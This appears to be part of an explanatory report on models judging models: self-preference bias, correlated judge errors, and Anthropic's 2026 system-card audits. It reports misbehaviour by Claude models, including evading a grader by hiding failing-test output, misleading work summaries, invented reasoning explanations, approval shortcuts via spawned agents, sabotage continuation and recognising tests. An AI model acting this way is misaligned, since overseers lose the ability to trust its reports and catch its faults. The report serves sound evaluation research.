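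GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own more than 90% of the time, and the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's real quality. If the judge gives its own answer 8 and the gold judgement is 7, only the extra point counts as self-preference.

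This still leaves out the judge's skill. A model that got a question wrong will often struggle to judge other answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing correct answer stays the same. They define self-preference as

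$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's worse answer})$$

They repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, using 16 models and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, it removed 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The results varied a lot between judges:

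| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mathematics | 42.7% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The largest excesses are based on little data because they come from large models, which make few mistakes. Qwen2.5 72B had only 20 wrong answers in mathematics. The results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which suggests that the remaining excess isn't just a shared belief.

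The GPT-4 row repeats part of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment and seems to reverse its result, but GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. GPT-4 picked other models' "worse" summaries about 70% of the time, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 probably judged summaries by different standards. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for subjective tasks like this one.

The 89.6% offers an auditor limited reassurance. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B picked its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time. Even without self-preference, a judge that approves about a third of wrong answers is a poor one.

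### Objective criteria

Clearer criteria might leave less room for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges answer yes-or-no questions that a program could also answer, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a certain test. For each judge they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

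If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models', the ratio is 1.5. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were significantly above it. On code, most were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20.15, although GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

A ratio of 20 can come from small numbers, for example if a judge passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models'. Part of the ratio may also come from shared error. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code, it may misread the problem again when judging the code, and would then pass the same mistake from any model. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and judge quality, but GPT-5 can still misread a question that is easy for most models.

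On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a committee of five judges did. The effect was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. Some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick (ratio 0.71), graded their own responses more strictly.

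### Authorship labels and writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7. The models' choices were still recognisable, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

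Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. Kimi K2.6 gave its own 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. No overall self-preference remained after Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

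They then told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Most judges both raised scores for their "own" selections and lowered them for those attributed to another model. In a smaller test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. So an auditor can introduce a bias by telling the judge that it wrote a text.

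The style of ordinary text may reveal to a judge which model wrote it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had models compare their own answers with a competitor's on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each answer consisted of an option and a reason for it. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was better only 66% of the time.

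Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Recognition and self-preference rose when the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer so that both were in the judge's style, although Mahbub and Feng had expected a further drop. Without differences in style, the judges apparently relied on which answer they agreed with.

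Hiding the author can therefore remove a bias towards a familiar style, but it cannot remove a belief that the models share. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison also suggests that the style effect was small for some of these judges. On the same set of questions, the excess was 6.5 points for Llama 4 Scout and below zero for two smaller models.

### How similar models' mistakes are

A judge from another developer can still make the same mistakes as the target. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition:

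$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Like Cohen's kappa, k is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right, and both get the same six questions wrong. They are both right on 86 questions and both wrong on 6, so c_obs is 0.92. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected value would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so k is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

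Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), counts only matching answers, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}, \qquad c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

D is the set of questions, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o. The chance level c^p_exp is the agreement expected by chance if each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose each question in the example has four options, both models are always certain, and they choose the same wrong option on four of the six shared mistakes. Then c^p_obs is 0.90, c^p_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.813, and CAPA is 0.46.

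Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. Among models of equal accuracy, similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

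A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so it tends to pass answers that match its own and fail those that don't. It will therefore pass the mistakes it would have made itself, even without any favouritism.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, as well as more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. But a shared developer or architecture doesn't reliably predict which models will make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

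These results come from exam questions and older models. A shared mistake about chemistry doesn't show that two models also share a wrong idea of what counts as flattery, so an auditor would have to measure how much their errors overlap on the behaviour being audited.

### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss 20% of the failures in a set of conversations. If m is this miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same failure is

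$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two model judges each miss 20% of failures and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 4% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, so the second judge misses 60% of the failures that the first one missed. With a correlation of 1, the second judge catches none of the failures that the first one missed.

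The shop's judge missed 28 of 140 conversations in which the chatbot promised a refund the shop didn't owe. A second judge with the same miss rate would find about 22 of those 28 if its misses were independent of the first judge's. If the correlation between their misses were 0.5, it would find only about 11, and both judges would miss the other 17 or so.

An auditor can't tell from two judges' verdicts how many cases both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and an auditor might try the same with two judges. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, each judge finds 112 cases and they have about 101 in common. If their misses were independent, this overlap would imply a total of 112 × 112 ÷ 101, or about 124 cases. Together the judges have found 123, so the auditor would conclude that they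 had missed one case, when they had missed 17.

A second judge also adds false alarms if the shop counts every conversation that either judge flags. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, together they wrongly flag almost 10% if their errors are independent and about 7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### A developer's rules, its model and its judge

SpecEval, which tests how closely models follow their developers' rules, deliberately uses the same model as target and judge. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "three-way consistency" for agreement between a developer's rules, its model's answers and the same model's verdicts on those answers. They consider this the minimum to expect of a developer.

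GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ahmed and colleagues picked prompts from across the range of ratings GPT-4.1 had given as a judge, to get a mix of compliant and non-compliant answers. The compliance rates, which ranged from 64% for Google to 82% for Anthropic, therefore don't measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary use. They also can't be used to rank the developers fairly, since each developer's model faced different rules and a different judge. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an older chatbot, and Google may never have trained its Gemini models to follow them.

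A low score shows an inconsistency but not its cause. The model may have broken the rule, the judge may have misread it, or the rule may be badly worded, as with the advice on CPR. Self-preference would normally raise the scores, so it can't explain the shortfall.

A high score would be harder to interpret. If a model has learned that "don't be preachy" only rules out quoting scripture, it can lecture users at length and still give itself a score of 100%. The scores changed little when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suggests that self-preference had little effect on the results, but all three models might still misread a rule in the same way.

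### A model judging its own program specifications

Computer programs allow a stricter test, because a judge's verdict can be compared with what happens when the code runs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) studied program specifications rather than behaviour specifications. A program specification states in a formal language which inputs a program must handle and which outputs are correct. Suppose a program has to find the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that accepts the position of any 20 is too weak, because it would approve a program that returns the position of the last 20.

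Models wrote specifications for 581 problems from the programming site Codeforces. Agarwal and colleagues turned these into runnable code and tested them on an average of 234 cases per problem. Many of the cases came from people who had tried to break each other's solutions. Some cases check whether a specification accepts what it should, and others check whether it rejects what it should. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed the acceptance tests on 77% of problems and both kinds of test on 58%.

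GPT-5.3-Codex then judged its own specifications. Of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests, it accepted 49, or 25.7%. The 95% interval is about 20% to 32%.

This result shows that GPT-5.3-Codex accepted faulty specifications, but it doesn't show self-preference, because the model judged only its own work and there was no second judge. To test for self-preference, researchers would need to have GPT-5.3-Codex also judge faulty specifications from another model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and have Gemini judge both sets. If GPT-5.3-Codex accepted about 26% of Gemini's faulty specifications too, difficulty detecting such errors would be a more likely explanation than self-preference.

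### Descriptions worded for the judge

A description can pass a test because the describer and the judge interpret its words the same way, even if people interpret them differently. Suppose the shop's describer writes that the chatbot is "transparent about deadlines", and the judge confirms this in 90% of held-out conversations. An employee who is given only that sentence and the same conversations counts every wrong deadline as a failure, and confirms the description in 60% of them. The models made no factual error about the chatbot, and the judge may not have favoured any model. An accurate description would have been "States a return deadline in its first reply".

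None of the self-preference experiments measures this problem directly, but Clifford and colleagues' work on recovered principles suggests that it is real. Two models agreed less often on which answer a principle favours than one model did with itself, so a judge's interpretation of a principle is partly specific to that judge.

Filtering can make this worse, because if a program drops every description that the judge doesn't confirm, the ones that remain will tend to be worded in the judge's own terms. An auditor can check for this by giving people and a second model the final wording, without the describer's notes or examples, and comparing their labels with the judge's.

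### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to not tell the judge who wrote a text. Judges should also score answers one at a time where possible, since Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly. Rewording an answer can hide its style, but it may also remove what the auditor is looking for, such as a flattering tone.

Letting the judge reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that written reasoning before the verdict reduced it in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on writing instructions, more reasoning effort did not help.

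Judges from other developers help more. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Judge quality mattered more than variety, so adding a weak judge just because another company built it may not help. Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. This is risky in an audit, because the dropped criteria may be important and filtering by disagreement won't catch errors that all the judges share.

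Executable tests avoid both self-preference and shared beliefs, provided a program gives the verdict. Pombal and colleagues' judges were biased even about commas, which a program can count without error. But if a model writes the tests or the answer key, its mistakes can still affect the verdict. Programs also can't determine whether a reply is manipulative or condescending.

Human labels cover these cases, and people are unlikely to share all of a model's mistakes. The labels should include conversations that every judge cleared, but a random sample of these may contain few errors. If the correlation is 0.5, about 17 of the roughly 1,280 conversations that both of the shop's judges cleared contain an unowed promise. A sample of 200 would include two or three on average, and none about 5% of the time. The shop would learn more by having people read conversations on subjects that models often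 get wrong, such as legal return periods, with the law in front of them.

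## Anthropic's 2026 system cards: Claude models auditing and reviewing Claude models

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a long report on its abilities and risks, called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, has a long chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends. Other Claude models did much of the work for this chapter by questioning Opus 4.8, scoring its behaviour, summarising what it had done during training, and reviewing a draft.

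People couldn't have read all the material. Anthropic's experts spent over a hundred hours on the assessment and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, but the tests produced tens or hundreds of thousands, and training produced even more. Tools running on Claude Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then reviewed the summaries and some of the transcripts.

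Most notably, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from its task's purpose. This happened in about 0.1% of training episodes, so someone reading 1,000 random transcripts would have found about one case. Anthropic came to regard it as the most concerning trend in the model's training. Opus 4.7 evidently kept enough of these cases in its summaries for people to notice them, but the summaries alone don't show what it left out.

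### The automated behavioural audit

Most of the chapter's general claims about Opus 4.8 rest on what Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit. It starts from about 1,300 short scenario descriptions, most of which people wrote. They cover attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and ordinary use. An investigator acts out each scenario much as in Bloom, but it can also write text that appears as the target's own, and go back to try a different approach. In some sessions the target works on a real but isolated computer, where it may continue a real coding session from inside Anthropic. A judge then scores the target's behaviour out of 10 on several dozen dimensions, such as sycophancy or cooperation with fraud.

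Anthropic ran every scenario with two investigators, for a total of about 2,600 investigations per model. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. According to its *System Card* (2026), its hacking skills made a general release too risky, so Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, who used it to defend software against attacks. The other was a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at drawing out misuse.

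Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. The audit changed each time:

| | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario descriptions | About 1,300 | About 1,450 | About 1,600 |
| Investigators | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 without safeguards | A Mythos-class model without safeguards | Opus 4.8 without safeguards and a Mythos model |
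| Judge | A Claude model | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
| Reviewer of the draft | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |

As with Bloom, the scores depend on the set-up as well as the target. When Anthropic switched to a new investigator for Sonnet 5, it considered the results no longer comparable with those published for Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. Definitions also change. In May, "sycophancy" covered excessive praise and validation of bad ideas, while in July it covered excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so a model that apologises too much would do worse by the July definition. Anthropic runs several older models through each new version of the audit, which lets readers compare models within a card rather than across cards.

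The averages are also hard to interpret on their own. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic explains that the absolute scores therefore depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. An auditor can't use them to support a claim such as "Opus 5 flatters users in 3% of conversations".

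For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed. Switching between them would never have turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant disadvantage. This is a fairly weak standard of agreement, because it allows one investigator to find a large difference where the other finds none. Both investigators were Claude models, so they may have overlooked the same approaches.

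In the July audit, Mythos 5 was both the judge and one of the models compared, yet it gave Opus 5 better scores than itself on most dimensions. This is some evidence that Mythos 5 doesn't strongly favour its own behaviour. The main comparison included only Claude models, so it can't show whether Mythos 5 favours Claude models in general.

### Grading a model against its constitution

A separate test measures how well Opus 4.8 follows the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. A model can satisfy much of it just by being polite and careful, so Anthropic picked 40 areas where the constitution calls for something more specific. An investigator received a description of one area, what an ordinary well-behaved model would do there, and how the behaviour described in the constitution differs. It then had to construct a scenario that made the target choose between the two behaviours.

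With about 25 conversations per area, this produced about 1,000 transcripts for each of four Claude models. Opus 4.7 graded every transcript on 15 dimensions, ranging from the overall spirit of the constitution to individual traits such as honesty. For each dimension, it received the relevant passages and brief guidance on applying them. Scores ran from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, with 0 meaning that the dimension hadn't come up or that the answer was competent but unremarkable. Opus 4.8 scored best, or statistically tied for best, on all 15 dimensions.

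This test has the same weakness as SpecEval. Anthropic acknowledges that the grades may reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. Honesty, for example, includes avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to escape controversy. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both treat a certain vague answer as tactful, Opus 4.8 will give that answer and Opus 4.7 will give it a high score.

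### Anthropic's test of self-preference

Anthropic doesn't think the grader's biases explain much of Opus 4.8's high scores, and refers to its own test of self-preference. In this test, a model grades transcripts of an AI agent at work from 0 to 10. In some of them the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The grader is told, in some cases falsely, that either Claude or another company's model was the agent. The measure is

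$$\text{bias} = \text{average score when attributed to Claude} - \text{average score when attributed to another AI}$$

Anthropic ran four versions, varying whether the grader was told that it was Claude and whether it could reason before giving a score. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any of them. Opus 4.7, the model that graded the constitution test, had a small but statistically significant bias, which reached 0.4 points in one version.

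The agent was actually a small Claude model unlike any of the graders. Anthropic chose it so that a grader's ability to recognise its own work wouldn't affect the result. The test therefore isolates how a grader responds to the name "Claude", much like Chae and colleagues' experiment with false authorship labels. It doesn't measure what a grader does when it recognises a familiar style without being told who wrote the work.

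It also can't detect the problem that Anthropic raised about its constitution test. A grader that mistakes a vague answer for tact would give it the same high score under either name, so the grader's measured bias would be zero. People who know the constitution could grade a sample of the same transcripts to find out how much this matters. If their scores put Opus 4.8 much closer to the other models than Opus 4.7's scores did, the similarity between grader and target would be a likely reason. Opus 4.7 also graded its own transcripts in the comparison and didn't put itself ahead of its successor overall, which is some evidence against strong favouritism.

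### Related evaluators and outside judges

The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a broader version of this criticism. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The post praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but objects that the evaluators mostly come from one model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how well Opus 4.8 recognises tests, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. According to the post, these problems show that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

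The best evidence against the objection about shared assumptions comes from Petri 3.0. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used it to compare models from several developers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 acted as investigators. Those two models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each transcript on six measures, including sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic published the three judges' average scores. Opus 4.8 was the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the measures.

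Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism. If the Claude judge gave Claude models misbehaviour scores that were 0.9 points too low and the other two judges were unbiased, the average would be only 0.3 points too low. If the GPT and Gemini judges also favour their own families, the effects partly cancel out for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but developers without a judge on the panel would be at a disadvantage. Separate results for each judge would be more informative, because if the GPT and Gemini judges also ranked Opus 4.8 first, favouritism by the Claude judge could hardly explain its position.

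Petri used only 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit, and the investigators had to invent every tool result, which makes the situations less realistic. Judges from different developers can also share mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found. The Petri result makes favouritism a less likely explanation for Opus 4.8's good scores, but all three judges could still have missed the same kind of misbehaviour.

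People at Meridian Labs and UK AISI also looked through some transcripts for behaviour that could compromise AI safety measures. They found only one clear and serious case, in which Opus 4.8 followed another AI system's instructions to misbehave. Anthropic describes this inspection as light, so it is only weak evidence about what the judges missed.

### Self-descriptions and conduct

Since the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic's audit has included a measure called "coherence between actions and views". The judge assesses how well a model's descriptions of itself, especially of how it makes ethical decisions, match its behaviour. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better on this than earlier models. Opus 5 later did better than both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

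These results look more favourable than the near-zero correlation between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of them, but both the models and the method differ. In the audit, a single judge reads the self-description together with the conduct and decides whether they match. If a model has called itself cautious, the judge may be more likely to read an ambiguous action as caution. Anthropic could test for this by having one judge predict the target's conduct from its self-description and a second judge score the conduct without seeing the description, then comparing the predictions with the scores.

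Another of Anthropic's tests compares a model's account of its work with a record of that work. The model receives a transcript, presented as its own, of a coding session that went partly wrong, for example because tests still fail or a feature is missing. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding undeserved praise such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Opus 4.8 left out the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Since the problems are in the transcript, an auditor can check whether a summary mentions them. Anthropic warns that the tested model did not write these transcripts, and that they are shorter than many of the real sessions in which models mislead users.

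A model can misdescribe its own reasoning, as Opus 5 did during training when it answered a visual puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed that the answer to this sort of puzzle was usually B. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent where the faces met, as if it had worked this out. A user who saw only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

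Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and found a surprising number of such overconfident answers, mostly in mathematics. The final model still had the best coherence score so far. The coherence measure focuses on ethical views, while the puzzle answer describes a method, so the two findings are compatible. Together they show that good self-knowledge in one area doesn't guarantee an honest account in another.

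Anthropic also measures how similarly a model behaves when the investigator repeats a scenario or varies its wording. Recent models score higher on this measure, which helps auditors because they can learn more from a few conversations with a model that rarely changes its behaviour. But Anthropic distinguishes this from having the same character across unrelated tasks, and says it has no clear measure of the subtler aspects of the latter. A model that behaves consistently across tests may also still behave differently outside them.

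### Recognising tests

A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. The simplest way to measure this recognition is to count how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Anthropic found such mentions in about 6% of Sonnet 5's audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Opus 5 made them less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

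But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also asked Opus 4.8, at the end of a sample of audit conversations, to rate how likely the conversation was to be a synthetic test. Anthropic compared these ratings with those for 89 real sessions from inside the company. Opus 4.8 easily distinguished the fully simulated conversations from the real ones, but had more trouble with the tests that used an isolated computer, which consist almost entirely of text from real sessions.

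Anthropic suspects that small clues in the style and plot of model-written text reveal that the conversations are simulated. If so, better judges can't fix this weakness of using models as investigators. Anthropic calls the result concerning because, as far as it knows, it had put far more effort into making these conversations realistic than most developers of such tests do.

UK AISI ran a related test, in which models had to distinguish real transcripts from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks. The July figures come from a new set of prompts that brought out the ability better:

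| Model | Accuracy in May | Accuracy in July |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 68% | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 79% | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 79% | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 88% |
| Opus 5 | – | 95% |

In July the models compared transcripts in pairs, so guessing would have given 50%. Better prompts raised Opus 4.8's accuracy from 79% to 86% and may raise scores further, so these figures are probably minimum estimates. Opus 5, the model best at this task, mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of UK AISI's main evaluation. The number of such remarks is therefore a poor measure of how many tests a model could recognise.

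UK AISI gave models transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research, and checked whether they would continue. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 may be much less inclined to sabotage research, or it may be better at recognising that it is being tested. UK AISI says it can't be confident that the good results reflect how Opus 5 behaves in real use.

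Anthropic argues that its results should still be taken seriously. When it altered Opus 4.8's internal activity to suppress signs that the model recognised a test, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. Anthropic also points out that the model gave a relative judgement, so it may have found the simulations less realistic than real sessions without regarding them as obvious fakes. Both points lower the risk that the results are misleading, though the experiment depends on how well Anthropic's method finds those signs. Anthropic also notes that a malicious model could hide its ability by giving misleading ratings.

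A target can also try to influence the judge. During internal use, a grader model was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from finishing before its software tests passed. After repeated rejections, Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced the grader's messages and found that the grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 also concluded that some of the failing tests were unfair. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this, and Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. A judge that reads whole transcripts would be harder to deceive this way, but in a long audit the judge often has to work from excerpts or summaries.

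### Claude's reviews of the drafts

Each of these three cards contains a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". For Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many of its internal Slack channels, including nearly all of the staff's discussion of the assessment. Mythos Preview could also direct other agents to look things up. It had to assess whether the draft misrepresented the internal findings or left out important concerns, and write a short summary for publication. The summary had to avoid revealing competitively sensitive information or drawing attention to ways of misusing the model.

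Anthropic had published a similar review with Opus 4.7. When Anthropic didn't tell the reviewer to avoid discussions of earlier reviews, the reviewer found that review and wrote a very similar one. A copied verdict adds no evidence, even if the draft is different, so Anthropic told the reviewer where such "spoilers" might be and asked it to avoid them. Anthropic did the same for the later cards.

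All three reviews called the drafts broadly fair and found no false or misleading claims about the internal findings. Their criticisms were more specific:

| Card | Reviewer | Main criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | No test looks specifically for gaming of the training process. The chapter doesn't connect its evidence that the model stops early and presents this as a matter of principle. One claim about late training needs checking against the released version. |
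| Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview | The text doesn't fully cover the model's shortcuts around human approval or the number of specific harms on which it got worse. One passage is gentler than the internal version. A caveat in the model's favour is missing. |
| Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | The draft omits how the model behaves when it manages other agents, whose claims it may pass on unchecked. It understates internal measurements of confident claims that the model later retracts. |

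Anthropic seems to have acted on some of these points. The published Sonnet 5 card describes the approval shortcuts, such as creating another agent to approve the model's own work. After the Opus 5 review, Anthropic revised the draft. It also plans to analyse settings with several agents and to develop new measures of overconfidence.

Other changes are harder to find. Anthropic agreed that it should ideally measure gaming of the training process better. Yet its key findings for Opus 4.8 still state that the speculation about graders didn't lead to more unwanted behaviour, and readers learn only from the review that no test had specifically targeted such gaming. The Opus 5 card's section on early users mentions overconfident claims and "theatrical retractions", but gives none of the measurements that Mythos 5 had found understated.

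The Sonnet 5 review shows how staff can influence the result. Anthropic published a version that Mythos Preview had revised after a short conversation with an employee about what the chapter was meant to cover. In the original, Mythos Preview criticised the chapter for not mentioning two areas in which Sonnet 5 handled suicidal users less well, a subject Anthropic normally covers outside the alignment chapter. It also raised concerns about leaks of confidential information, but concluded after further investigation that these hadn't become more common overall. Both changes may have been reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed them in a caption. But models often defer to the person they are talking to, so publishing the original review alongside the revision would let readers judge the changes for themselves.

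Unlike outside critics, the reviewer can compare the draft with what staff said to each other, which makes it useful for finding omissions. It can't find a behaviour that nobody at Anthropic noticed, since the internal discussions wouldn't mention it either. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the reviewing model had also judged the audit transcripts. If it failed to recognise some kind of misbehaviour as a judge, it would be unlikely to notice that the draft left it out.

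Anthropic told the reviewer to concentrate on high-level considerations rather than small mistakes, and at least one small mistake remains in the Opus 4.8 card. The card describes the drop in misleading coding summaries from 27.6% to 3.7% as fivefold, when it is more than sevenfold. The error doesn't affect any conclusion, but it shows that a favourable review doesn't mean the reviewer checked the figures.

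Three favourable verdicts could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewer is lenient. Anthropic could test this by planting errors in drafts, much as researchers plant behaviours in models to test auditing methods. It could remove a serious finding from one copy of a draft, soften another finding in a second copy, and leave a third copy unchanged, then give each copy to a fresh instance of the reviewer. The share of planted errors that the reviewers reported would help show how far to trust a favourable review.

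## Human auditors working with model-written suggestions

Nearly all of these methods, from the appliance shop's twelve sentences to Anthropic's system cards, leave the final decision to a person. How much protection this gives depends on what people do with a model's draft. Five studies with human participants offer evidence on this, although none had auditors review a list of general descriptions like the shop's.

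### Descriptions that were true by design

Cabrera and colleagues studied the easiest case for people reading the descriptions, because the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and knew they were right. The "AI" in their experiments was a set of prepared answers, which let them control how often it was wrong. Each participant classified 30 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, 30 satellite images by what they showed, or 30 birds by species. The AI was right 95% of the time on 20 of the items. The other ten came from two groups, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and the AI was right on two out of five in one group and one out of five in the other.

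A third of the participants worked without the AI, and another third saw only its answers. The rest saw its answers and, on the ten hard items, a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

For reviews and birds, participants with descriptions were significantly more accurate overall than those without the AI. For satellite images there was no difference. Participants got about 90% of these right unaided and could spot the AI's mistakes without a warning. Participants with descriptions did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than those who saw only the AI's answers. With about 23 people per group after exclusions, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

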